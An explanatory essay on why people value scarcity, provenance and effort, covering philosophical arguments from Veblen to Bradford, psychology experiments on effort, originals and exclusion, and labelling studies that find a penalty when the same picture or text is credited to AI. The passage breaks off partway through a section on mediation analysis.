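# Human values that depend on scarcity and effort, and what AI abundance does to them

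## What it means to value scarcity, provenance or effort

People often value a thing for more than what it is like to use or look at. A violin can be worth more because few like it survive or because a famous player owned it, and a carving can be worth more because it took a year to make. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have all studied such values, mostly under different names and with little reference to one another. The subject became practical in the 2020s, when AI systems began to produce good images, texts, songs and games at almost no cost. If good work no longer implies rare skill or long labour, people may stop valuing skill and labour where these mattered only as signs of good work, but may continue to value them for other reasons.

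In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon, then worth ten to twenty dollars, with a machine-made aluminium spoon worth ten to twenty cents. The cheap spoon is usually the better tool. Veblen expected readers to object that the silver spoon also pleases the eye, and he answered with two hypothetical cases. In the first, the owner of a supposedly hand-wrought spoon learns that it is an imitation that only a trained eye could detect. Veblen argued that the spoon's usefulness to its owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would fall at once by "some eighty or ninety per cent, or even more", although its line and surface have not changed. In the second, the machine-made spoon looks so much like the silver one that only its lighter weight gives it away. It would gain almost nothing from the likeness, so long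 as it stayed cheap and was not a novelty. Veblen concluded that much of what people call pleasure in beauty is pleasure in cost.

The percentages are Veblen's guesses, and his two spoons differ in metal (silver and aluminium) as well as in how they were made. A buyer could therefore prefer the silver spoon simply because they like silver, which conspicuous waste isn't needed to explain. A better comparison would be two identical silver spoons, one made by hand and one by machine. Veblen mentions a machine-made silver spoon only in passing, to say that it works just as well.

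### Rarity, provenance and effort

Someone might prefer the smith's spoon for any of several reasons, and one is its *rarity*. *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, by the philosopher Gwen Bradford, defines an object as rare when it has a feature that very few objects share and that sets them apart from a class whose other members are much alike. The Inverted Jenny, an American stamp of 1918, is rare because only one sheet, of 100 stamps, came out with the aeroplane upside down. Snowflakes all differ, but they aren't rare in this sense because there is no standard snowflake for them to depart from. Rarity depends on what else exists, so the original stamps would stop being rare if the Post Office printed a million more with the aeroplane upside down.

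*Provenance* is the history of who made an object, how they made it, and who has owned it. New objects can't have some kinds of history. For example, no piano built today can have belonged to the late Glenn Gould.

*Effort* is the time, skill and trouble that went into making something. Strictly, it is part of provenance, which includes how a thing was made, but it needs separate treatment because two works by the same person can take very different amounts of effort. A five-minute sketch and an altarpiece can both be authentic works by the same painter, though the altarpiece took far more effort.

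Scarcity, provenance and effort can each occur without the others. The Inverted Jenny is rare, but it took no more effort to print than any other stamp. A workshop can spend months on each rug and still make thousands in the same pattern. An ordinary shop dress with a thousand identical copies acquires a provenance when a princess wears it.

The *human premium* is the extra rating or price that a work gets because people believe a human made it. An AI-made work can therefore get the premium if people mistakenly think it was made by a human. The premium can come from scarcity, provenance or effort, since people who hear that a person made a picture tend to assume that it took a while, that there are few like it and that someone took responsibility for it.

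Cheap AI output separates features that used to come together. A good portrait nearly always took days of work by someone who had trained for years, and because such people were few, so were good portraits. A buyer who wanted a good likeness also got the labour, the maker and the scarcity, and never had to find out which of them was worth paying for on its own. Factories had already separated these features for spoons and cloth. AI does the same for portraits, poems and songs, since a good picture can now be made in seconds, in as many variants as anyone requests, and without an author in the ordinary sense.

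### Four reasons to care about effort

Suppose a press makes a silver spoon in a few seconds, and the spoon is as good as a smith's. How we should value the pressed spoon depends on why people cared about the smith's labour.

The simplest reason to value effort is that it can be evidence of quality. Few buyers can judge a solder joint by eye, but most can see that somebody took trouble, and trouble used to go with quality, so effort works as a proxy for it. Veblen acknowledged that the marks of costly finish usually give "evidence of skill and effective workmanship", and he thought this was largely how such marks came into fashion. A buyer who values effort only as evidence should pay as much for a machine-pressed spoon as for one made by a smith, once convinced that the two are equally good. Good information about quality should therefore shrink the premium for handwork, though habit may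 delay this, and the premium may last a long time where quality stays hard to check.

Some people may also value effort for itself. "A display of efficient workmanship is pleasing simply as such", Veblen wrote, even when the result is futile. Assuring such a buyer that a machine-made object is just as good would not make up for the missing effort. They would probably pay more for work that took longer or was more difficult, and care little about who did it. They would value an unknown worker's drudgery highly and a master's effortless sketch rather little, which suggests that few people care about effort alone. It is also unclear whether the labour of the many people who worked for years on the machine should count.

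People can also value an object for its connection to its maker. A letter or a child's drawing connects its owner to someone who meant something by it, and the effort matters as a sign that they meant it. A person who values handwork for this reason should still prefer a human-made object even if it took only two minutes to make. The preference should be strong for a wedding song and weak for a spoon. An exact replica made by someone else should lack most of the original's value, but a machine-made object should keep some of that value if a person directed the machine closely and meant the result.

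Veblen put most weight on exclusivity. Hand labour is costly, so few people can own much of what it produces, and the owner enjoys the comparison. Economists call such things positional goods, because their value to the owner depends on others having less of them or none. His best evidence is that by 1899 well-bred diners found candlelight softer and kinder to the eye than gas or electric light, though nobody had noticed this thirty years earlier, when candles were about the cheapest household light. Similarly, the small irregularities of handmade goods came to count as beauties only after machines could make more perfect goods more cheaply, and he thought John Ruskin and William Morris's enthusiasm for rough handwork would have been impossible before then. If exclusivity is the reason, the machine-pressed spoon loses value because anyone can have one, and it would lose just as much if a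 million low-paid smiths had made such spoons by hand. The value should return if the press made only one spoon and the die was then destroyed, even though the spoon was not made by hand.

| Why the person cares about effort | Value of an equally good object that a machine makes in seconds | Finding that would support this reason |
|---|---|---|
| It is evidence of quality | Full value, once people trust the quality | The human premium shrinks when people can check quality directly |
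| It has worth in itself | Lasting loss | The premium rises with hours and difficulty, whoever did the work |
| It ties the owner to a maker who meant something | Lasting loss, greatest for personal and expressive things | The premium survives for quick work and depends on who made the object and why |
| It keeps the good exclusive | Loss for as long as the object is plentiful | The premium falls when human work is plentiful too, and a machine-made object in a tiny edition fetches more |

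If an experiment shows only that people rate a "human" picture above an "AI" picture, the result fits every row. To tell the reasons apart, the experimenter has to vary something else, such as the hours of work, the size of the edition or what the buyer knows about quality.

Veblen's theory can explain even a private preference for handwork. He thought that people first looked down on cheap living because it showed that a person could not afford better, and later looked down on cheap things as such. By his time, he wrote, they felt uplifted by hand-wrought silver even at a meal that no outsider would see. A buyer who still prefers handwork in private, with full information about quality, seems to value effort for itself, but Veblen could say that the buyer is following a habit whose original reason has been forgotten. That is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to refute, since both display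 in company and indulgence in private count in its favour.

### How history can matter for its own sake

People have long suspected that caring about effort or a maker for its own sake is a confusion, because if two spoons are exactly alike, it seems that neither can be better. The British philosopher G. E. Moore supplied the principle behind this suspicion. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, Moore (1922) called a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and to what degree, depends solely on the thing's own nature. Two exactly similar things must therefore have it to the same degree, whatever their circumstances. This requires more than objectivity. Moore pointed out that if "better" meant "favoured by evolution", it would be an objective matter which of two types was better, but the value would not be intrinsic, because the answer could reverse under different laws of nature.

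The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) links this definition to a thought experiment in Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903), usually called the isolation test. To find out what is good in itself, one considers which things would be good if they existed entirely alone. If each silver spoon were alone in the universe, there would be no smith, no factory and no neighbours with worse spoons, and so no reason to prefer either spoon. But in *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, Moore held that by far the most valuable things are certain states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Contact with a craftsman might be one of these, but the spoon would then be a means to that contact and would have no extra worth of its own.

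The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), replied in effect that Moore had treated two questions as one. The first is whether people value a thing for its own sake (*final* value) or for the sake of something else (*instrumental* value). The second is whether the thing has its value in itself (*intrinsic* value) or gets it from something outside (*extrinsic* value). If these questions are separate, a thing can be worth having for its own sake because of how it relates to other things, which makes its value both final and extrinsic.

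Most of the debate that followed centers on three examples, all of which Miles Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016) before attacking them. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who long for one will not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it keeps the cold out better, and they may list the coat beside travel or peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. Yet nobody would think about coats without cold weather and a good deal of social symbolism. Shelly Kagan argued in *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998) that even past usefulness might give a thing value as an end. His example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. It served its purpose long ago, but Kagan suggests that the world would be poorer if somebody destroyed it.

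The third example is one of Princess Diana's dresses. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, say that admirers value it just because it belonged to her. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to someone famous. They reply that a wish for connection may well explain how the attitude arose, but that admirers do not value the dress as a useful object. They compare it to a wilderness that no human has touched, which can keep its value for people who could never visit it.

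They also clear up an ambiguity that matters for handmade goods. Perhaps nothing would have value unless people cared about it. Even so, if people value a spoon for its shape, its value is intrinsic in Moore's sense, because it depends on a feature of the spoon itself. The value rests on a relation only when they value the spoon because the smith made it. The smith's spoon can therefore be worth more than an otherwise identical one without contradiction. The distinction doesn't settle whether it is worth more, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen set that kind of question aside.

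A follower of Moore could reply that the value belongs to a state of affairs rather than to the object. On this view, the fact that a dress with that history exists is good, and the history is an internal part of that fact. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the order wrong, since the existence of the dress matters only because the dress does. They add that it is hard to say whether the good fact is that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. The dispute changes little for anyone asking what will happen to handmade goods, because on either account a perfect replica lacks some of the original's value.

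Tucker raises a more basic objection, that a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. The pen matters because of the good it helped to bring about, and the dress matters because Diana's life mattered. Had she been a villain, the dress would have a different value. Tucker concludes that these are cases of sentimental value. The disagreement is about whether an object can matter for its own sake when its importance comes from something else, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept the dress's does. Tucker may be right about the word "final", but sentimental value still attaches to one object and not to an identical copy, so the predictions for a person who cares about the maker do not change.

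This literature gives less support to rarity than to provenance as a source of value. Rarity was once a favourite example of a relation that adds value, although Kagan held that it could only enhance something already good. Bradford gives the example of a toothbrush that comes out of a faulty machine curled like a corkscrew, which is unique but worthless. Her main argument starts from the premise that if something has value for its own sake, there is some reason to bring about more of that value. Destroying all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius instruments would make the last one unique. If uniqueness added value, that would be a reason to destroy the others, even if a heavily outweighed one, but Bradford finds no reason at all to do so.

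On her view, the last Stradivarius is so precious because its good features include historical ones that no new object can have. This gives people a reason to preserve it, but no reason to make more unique objects. The argument strongly supports the value of old things, because new pictures, whether by machines or people, cannot add to the number that Monet painted. It gives less support to the value of handwork in general, because new objects can also be handmade.

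### Perfect fakes

Philosophers of art had long argued over a version of the two-spoons question that concerns forged paintings. In *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965), Alfred Lessing discussed Han van Meegeren's *Supper at Emmaus*, which experts in the 1930s had hailed as a great Vermeer. It was a new picture in an old style, not a copy. Lessing held that the painting was exactly as beautiful after it was exposed as a forgery as before, and that a perfect fake therefore loses nothing aesthetic. It does lack originality, because Vermeer had worked out that way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren only had to follow him. Lessing treated this as a real failing that concerns the painting's place in art history rather than its appearance.

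Denis Dutton argued in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that to judge a work of art is always partly to judge what someone achieved. He held that every work is also a performance, the end of a process in which someone solved problems and overcame obstacles with the means at hand. In his example, a listener praises a pianist's dazzling speed on a new recording, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring a feat that nobody performed.

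Lessing's side can answer that praise for the pianist is separate from praise for the music. The two views also lead to different expectations about pictures honestly labeled "AI", where there is no fraud. If people judge as Lessing thinks they should, the label may lower the price they offer or their admiration for whoever produced the picture, but it should not change their rating of its beauty. If they judge as Dutton thinks they should, the label should lower their rating of the work itself, because they are partly rating the achievement.

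## Psychology experiments on effort, rarity and originals

Lessing and Dutton disagreed about whether a picture's history should change anyone's opinion of the picture. Psychologists have studied whether it does. In a typical experiment, two groups see the same object but hear different accounts of its history, and the researchers compare how the groups rate or price it. They assign people to the groups at random, so a large enough difference between the groups must come from the account. The best-known of these experiments predate good AI pictures, and their participants had only human makers in mind.

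### Stated hours of work

In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Justin Kruger and colleagues named the habit of judging something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. In their first experiment, participants read a poem, then rated it and guessed what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Some were told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and others 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and guessed a higher price.

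The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that *12 Lines* took 4 hours and *Big Abstract* took 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had. Their estimates of the paintings' value followed the same pattern. Participants who called themselves art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

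In the third experiment, participants rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. For the last piece, half were told that the blacksmith had worked on it for 110 hours and half were told 15. The researchers also varied the sharpness of the picture. The longer time again raised the ratings, and the effect was larger when the picture was blurred.

Participants relied more on the blacksmith's hours when the picture was blurred, as we would expect if they took the hours as evidence of quality. If the hours had worth in themselves, they should have counted equally whether the picture was sharp or blurred. The result therefore supports the first of the four reasons for valuing effort, that it is a proxy for quality. It doesn't exclude the others, because some of the effect in the sharp pictures could have a different source. The art experts' results are harder to explain, since people who know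 about paintings should need the hint less. But anyone can call themselves an expert, and even a real expert may find little in an abstract painting to judge its quality by.

Effort is a sensible proxy for quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychology of art, points out that paintings and books usually improve when more time is spent on them, although inspiration sometimes produces something excellent quickly.

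Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with people recruited online. They confirmed the result for paintings but not the one for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. The results may differ because participants who judged paintings could compare two figures, whereas someone told only that a poem took 18 hours may not know whether that is long. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempts. The armour experiment, which best distinguishes between the possible explanations for the effect, therefore still rests on the original data.

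Long hours do not always make people think better of a work. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only those prompted to think about effort inferred high quality from long hours. In a second experiment, asking about the artist's talent before the work's quality was enough to change the inference. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, used twenty everyday drawings instead of professional work and reported that effort counted against them (an "effort-derogation effect"), perhaps because long labour over a simple sketch suggests that the person found it difficult. These results fit the idea that people treat effort as evidence about quality, since long hours can suggest either diligence or a lack of talent. Someone who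 valued labour for itself would have no reason to change their mind after a reminder about talent.

The number of people who share the work also matters. Pacific Standard's *Artists Working Solo Create the Finest Work* describes an experiment in which Smith and Newman showed 222 adults a Tara Donovan sculpture built from millions of stacked plastic cups. Participants were told that one, two, three or five artists had made it, and their ratings of its quality fell as the number rose. The sculpture took the same total labour however many artists there were, so participants can't simply have been judging it by total labour. They may have considered the effort per artist, or they may have liked the idea that a single person made the whole sculpture.

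People also use effort to decide who deserves to be paid. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) ran seven studies with 1,463 participants, who read about one person supplying an idea and another carrying it out. Participants favoured the labourer when judging who deserved ownership and money, even if they had supplied the idea themselves. Perceived effort was central to explaining this preference. A buyer who thinks this way might pay more for laborious work out of fairness, without thinking it any better. Fairness is not among the four reasons, and it would give buyers no reason to pay extra for a machine's output. All these participants were judging other people's effort, whereas the IKEA effect is people's fondness for things they put together themselves.

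### Handmade goods

The word "handmade" implies that a person did the work, but not how many hours it took. The marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer ran four studies on how the word affects buyers. In one task, described in their publisher's summary, *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), participants imagined buying a gift for someone close to them. They read about machine-made mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery, then saw handmade equivalents, some with hearts or the words "made with love". Participants clearly preferred the handmade versions as gifts for people they loved. Many would also pay up to 17% more for handmade goods in general.

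The researchers attribute the effect to buyers' feeling that the product contains the maker's love. In an interview, handWERK's *Made with Love*, Schreier said buyers reason that a craftsman must love the craft, or he would have chosen another trade, and that this love passes through his hands into the object. He added that buyers expect handmade goods to have higher quality, take more elaborate work and differ slightly from one another. The researchers controlled statistically for quality, effort, uniqueness, authenticity and pride, and perceived love still explained an important part of the effect.

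Statistical controls of this kind depend on how well the questionnaire measures each belief, so the comparison between recipients is more convincing. Participants were keener to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant recipients. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they only wanted the best-performing product. Beliefs about quality cannot easily explain this, because a gift is equally well made whoever receives it. The pattern fits much better with the idea that people value handwork for its connection to a maker who meant something by it.

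The connection is odd, though, because the buyer may not know who made the mug, and the maker has never heard of the husband. *Folk theories of artifact creation* (Judge, Fernando and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader Western belief that makers pass some of their properties on to the things they make. People can hold such a belief about a maker who doesn't exist, and some sellers label factory goods "handmade". How much the label helps sales also depends on the shopper. Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2025) reported research on handmade and machine-made labels led by its doctoral student Tuba Degirmenci. Degirmenci concluded that emotional language appeals to people who choose gifts slowly, but that sellers shouldn't give hurried shoppers details of production.

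In *The mind in the object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) argue that people value art, jewellery and fine pottery because someone has turned an expression into a physical thing. This explains the appeal of handwork without assuming that the maker's love is transferred to the object. The effect appears when people think about the object's symbolic side and believe that its creator controlled how the expression took shape. This would explain why the same person pays extra for a hand-thrown vase but buys the cheapest bucket. They think it also explains why people prefer originals to duplicates.

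### Originals and duplicates

In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom asked why an original artwork is worth more than a perfect copy. In five experiments, participants read stories in which someone duplicated an object. They valued a duplicate painting well below the original, but the gap was much smaller for ordinary artefacts such as cars. Duplication turns one object into two in both cases, so a general dislike of copies or a general taste for rarity cannot explain why the gap was larger for paintings.

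Newman and Bloom proposed two explanations. One is that people see an artwork as the result of a unique creative performance, much as Dutton had argued. On this view, copying a picture is a different act from first working it out, even if the two canvases match exactly. To test this, Newman and Bloom varied how the second painting came about. Participants marked it down less when it matched the first by coincidence than when it was a copy.

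The other explanation is contagion, the idea that an object keeps something of a person who has touched it. Consistent with this, participants valued an artwork more when the artist had been in closer physical contact with it. A painting usually involves both performance and contact, but a digital picture has no canvas that the artist touched, so contact can't add to its value. The artist may still have achieved something by making it.

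One might object that these participants were only reporting how the art market works. Everybody knows that originals sell for more than copies, and people can say so without caring about originals. This objection is reasonable for the basic comparison between originals and copies. It is less persuasive for the coincidental painting, because there is no market in paintings that match by accident, so participants had no prices to remember.

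Price and pleasure may also respond differently. Researchers have so far failed to find a difference in aesthetic experience between a physical artwork and its digital reproduction. *How are real artworks and reproductions judged?* tested whether this is because people judge each picture relative to some reference point, and found that this did not explain it. Wolz and Carbon discuss an earlier experiment by Leder, who presented Van Gogh paintings as forgeries. The forgery label reduced ratings of familiarity but not of pleasantness. Lessing would have expected this, but with only 12 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and Wolz and Carbon found the result counter-intuitive.

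Some evidence also supports Dutton. Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues (2012), in *A rose by any other name*, found that people rate a poem more highly when they believe a well-known poet wrote it. They were rating the poem itself, not its price. But a famous name is also evidence of quality, and a reader who trusts it may look harder for merits in a difficult poem. The result therefore shows that beliefs about the maker affect judgments of the work, but it doesn't show that readers care about the maker for any reason beyond what the name suggests about quality.

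### Scarcity in a cookie jar

People respond to rarity, even though Bradford's argument about the Stradivarius instruments implies that rarity alone gives nobody a reason to value a thing. In *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Stephen Worchel, Jerry Lee and Akanbi Adewole (1975) gave students a chocolate-chip cookie from a jar holding either ten cookies or two and asked them to rate it. Students found the cookies from the jar of two more desirable and thought they should cost more, but did not think they tasted better.

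The experimenter brought some students a jar of ten cookies, then replaced it with a jar of two before they tasted one. These students valued the cookies more than students who had seen only two from the start. Ratings were higher when the cookies had become scarce because other participants wanted them than when they had become scarce by accident.

The shortage itself seems to have made people want the cookies more. Demand could have had some of its effect by suggesting that the cookies were good, but the students had tasted them and did not find them any better, and an accidental shortage is no evidence of quality. One suggestion is that people resent losing an option and so want it more, which would explain why a new shortage had more effect than a constant one.

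The experiment also included the opposite change, from two cookies to ten, which is closer to what happens when a machine makes a good cheap. Students rated these cookies lower than cookies that had been plentiful all along. If the result generalises, people might for a time value a good that has lost its scarcity less than an equally common good that was never scarce. A cookie experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly as the change took only a few minutes and the students were not spending their own money.

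### Barring other people from buying

The jar that other participants had emptied raises the possibility that people enjoy having what others want and cannot get. The economists Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, turned this idea into a model and tested it with real purchases. In their simplest case, with two people and one object, the value of the object to person i is

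Uᵢ = vᵢ + α · max(0, vⱼ − vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is what the object is worth to person i as something to use or look at, and vⱼ is what it is worth to person j, who goes without. α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures how much person i enjoys person j's unmet desire. If person j wants the object less than person i does, the second term is zero. In a larger group, person j is whoever would gain the most from having the object. Somebody who already has one and needs only one doesn't count, because their desire has been satisfied.

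Suppose that a print is worth $10 each to Ann and Ben and $30 to Carla, and that the seller knows this. Charging each of them that much brings in $50. If the seller refuses to sell to Carla and α is 0.9, Ann and Ben each value the print at 10 + 0.9 × (30 − 10) = $28, so the seller earns $56. If α is 0.5, Ann and Ben would pay only $20 each, and the seller would earn more by selling to all three. Real sellers rarely know what each customer would pay, but Imas and Madarász prove that a monopolist facing such buyers can also gain by excluding some at random, if there are enough of them.

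Their first experiment had 118 participants in groups of four, six or eight, who could buy a custom T-shirt that was not on sale elsewhere. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more than that price bought the shirt for it, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of the group to decide who would lose the chance to buy. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 among those who could still buy after others had been barred.

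Perhaps barring people made the shirts seem scarce, or made those who remained feel lucky. The second experiment, with 274 participants, kept the supply constant by auctioning one shirt in every session. Random exclusion raised the average bid by $0.78, in a study where the average was $1.41, although economists expect bids to fall when there are fewer rivals. In other sessions the experimenter barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and everyone knew this. The model predicts no extra pleasure from this kind of exclusion, and the average bids were close to those in auctions open to everyone. The direct comparison between the two kinds of exclusion is less secure, because the difference was statistically clear only in the groups of six.

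The third experiment is the strongest evidence for the motive. Imas and Madarász recruited 446 people online, offered them a print of a painting by one of the two economists, and matched each person with three strangers. Participants said how much they would pay for the print if one, two or three of the strangers could be barred from buying it, each by a separate coin flip. The experimenters carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. Among participants who knew the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer rose from $3.67 with one coin flip to $3.99 with two and $4.35 with three. The number of coin flips made no significant difference among those who knew the strangers wanted it no more than they did.

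Scarcity in general should have affected both groups, and so should a wish to please the experimenter by offering more when more people might miss out. The difference between the groups suggests that the effect came from other people's frustrated desire. When the strangers were at least as keen, only 51% of participants offered more as more people risked exclusion, while 29% offered the same and 20% offered less. Some of those who offered less may have disliked profiting from others' bad luck.

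In the last experiment, 100 people named a price for the same print in two situations, one in which everybody could buy and one in which a random 60% could. Their median offer was $4 in the first situation and $6 in the second. Imas and Madarász calculated that a seller whose costs were at least $2 a print would make more profit by selling only to the smaller group.

The model also explains some things that Veblen had to attribute to habit. A good imitation diamond looks the same to onlookers, so a buyer who only wanted to display wealth could wear the imitation and keep the money. In the model, a real diamond gives its owner extra private pleasure because other people want one and can't afford it. Unlike Veblen's account, the model made a prediction that could have failed, which is that excluding people should have no effect when they are less keen on the item.

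The model implies that exclusion adds no value when excluded buyers can get a perfect substitute for the same price or less. Cheap pictures would therefore take away the pleasure of owning an exclusive one only if the people who couldn't have it stopped wanting it.

### Long-run change

All these studies measure what people think or pay on one occasion. Participants are randomly assigned, so when two groups hear different numbers of hours or face different numbers of excluded buyers, and nothing else differs, the difference in their answers is very likely caused by that change. But the participants formed their habits in a world where good work usually took a long time and originals were hard to come by. Someone who uses hours as evidence of quality might keep doing so for years after the evidence had become worthless, or might stop within months. A preference that looks like love of the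 maker might fade just as fast if it is really an old rule of thumb.

To find out how abundance changes these values, researchers would have to follow the same people through years of it, or compare generations who grew up with different amounts. The change might not go in one direction. In Veblen's example, candles became charming only after better lighting had replaced them.

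## Labelling experiments: the same work credited to a human or to AI

The experiments on stated hours and duplicate paintings compared human makers with one another. In the late 2010s, researchers began using the same method to compare human makers with AI. In a labelling experiment, participants rate the same picture on the same scales, but each sees a randomly assigned label crediting either a person or an AI system. The human premium, measured in ratings, is the average rating under the human label minus the average under the AI label.

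One of the two labels has to be false. Many researchers use only AI pictures and credit half of them to people, so that real differences in quality between human and AI work can't affect the ratings. They also have to decide whether each participant sees one label or both. Someone who rates thirty pictures, some marked "human" and some "AI", can't help comparing the two kinds, which isn't possible for someone who sees only one label.

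### Pictures

*Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) used thirty images from Artbreeder, a website that generates pictures. Half were abstract and half showed recognisable things. Each of the 149 participants saw about half the images labelled "human-created" and the rest "AI-created", with the labels randomised separately for each person. Participants rated how much they liked each image, how beautiful and profound it was, and how much money it would be worth.

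The human label raised ratings of liking by 0.17 standard deviations, beauty by 0.22, profundity by 0.47 and worth by 0.61. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.) In a second experiment, with another 148 people, the human label raised liking and beauty by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and worth by half a point. Lessing would have expected the AI label to lower a work's price but not its beauty. Dutton would have expected beauty to fall too, and it did, though in the first experiment it fell only about a third as far as worth.

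In six experiments with 2,965 participants, also published in 2023, Horton, White and Iyengar found that the size of the gap depends partly on comparison. In the first experiment, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of the same styles. The researchers labelled the pictures as human or AI work at random, and each participant saw both labels. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The largest falls were in how expensive (0.45) and how skilful (0.30) the pictures seemed. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the human and AI pictures apart without the labels.

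In the second experiment, participants saw either only AI labels or no labels. Those who saw AI labels still thought the pictures less expensive and less skilful, but the label no longer made a significant difference to ratings such as colourfulness and complexity. A third experiment, which used explicit human labels, found the same. Seeing both labels together therefore seems to exaggerate their effect on how a picture looks, while the effect on perceived skill and price persists without the comparison.

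*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pools, by type of judgement, the results of experiments that had appeared by September 2024.

| What participants judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and other basic visual features | 6 | 16 | Small fall |
| Beauty, liking and feelings such as awe | 27 | 94 | Small fall |
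| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate fall |

These averages use 159 of the 191 effect sizes that de Rooij collected, according to Dolan (2026), *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*. The finding about colour and shape is the most surprising and has the least evidence behind it. People might actually see AI pictures as duller, or participants who disapprove of a picture may mark it down on every scale.

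Results varied so much that de Rooij doubts there is one stable bias. When the work had a recognisable subject, the penalty was smaller on meaning but larger on emotional response. The penalty was also stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries, and stronger among older participants. De Rooij suggests that the age difference may reflect a generational shift, but laboratory participants are often students, so age and setting are hard to separate. The pattern has exceptions. Bellaiche and colleagues found no link with age in their first experiment, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Will people embrace AI art?*, found a clear penalty among 60 Chinese students with an average age of 21, who rated 80 paintings in a laboratory.

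### Writing

In the first experiments on writing, the AI label had a smaller effect. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, asked 1,383 Americans to read a short piece by ChatGPT about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. Crediting it to ChatGPT instead of "an author" made no significant difference to ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment. In a second experiment, 1,342 people read ChatGPT's poems about impermanence, regret or memory, and the AI label lowered all three ratings, mainly for poems in the first person. The researchers suggested that readers object when a machine seems to describe human experience.

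Further experiments did not support that explanation. The project grew to sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, and the later ones found a penalty for prose as well. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. The penalty was not consistently larger for first-person writing than for third-person writing, or for stories about humans than for stories about aliens, animals or robots. In one experiment, giving the AI a name and a face seemed to increase the penalty, but two repeats found no such effect. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, quotes Raj as saying that the team had tried to "break" the effect and failed.

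The drop in ratings is modest but harder to dismiss than the results for pictures. Each participant typically read one text under one label, so the penalty did not depend on a side-by-side comparison. In most of the experiments, the supposed human author was only "a participant in a prior study", with no reputation that could have raised the ratings.

### Awe and empathy

Art can also change how people feel about its subjects. *Less Awe-some Art* (White and Ponce de Leon, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 1,598 participants, which found that people felt less awe, and then less empathy, when they believed AI had made a picture or poem. *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes the individual studies. In the first, visitors to two art museums saw AI pictures of miners, garment workers and disaster survivors. Those who thought a person called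 Jamie Kendricks had painted them felt more empathy for the people shown. The second study found the same with paintings made by humans, and the third added poems and a measure of awe.

In the fourth study, people passing through an office lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then donate part of their participation payment to charity. Those who believed that AI had painted it were less likely to donate. This evidence is valuable because donating, unlike rating a painting, costs participants money.

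White and Ponce de Leon think that viewers stop searching for meaning when they believe nobody put it there. Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* quotes White saying that such viewers "don't get that aha moment". Participants in the fifth study did find a painting of tsunami survivors less vast when it was credited to AI, and they felt less need to revise their ideas in response to it.

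A simpler explanation may apply to pictures of disasters. A painter who shows a tsunami may have been there, or at least studied it, so the picture is a kind of testimony. Viewers may assume that the people in an AI picture never existed, and feel less empathy for them without feeling less awe. This couldn't explain a loss of awe at poems about nature, but it might explain part of the effect on empathy and donations.

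### Why mediation does not prove a cause

Many of these researchers tried to explain the penalty with a mediation analysis. For example, the AI label might make a story seem *a* points less authentic, and among people who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity might go with *b* extra points of appeal. The researcher would then attribute *a* × *b* points of the penalty to authenticity. If little or none of the penalty remains, the researcher describes authenticity as fully mediating the effect.

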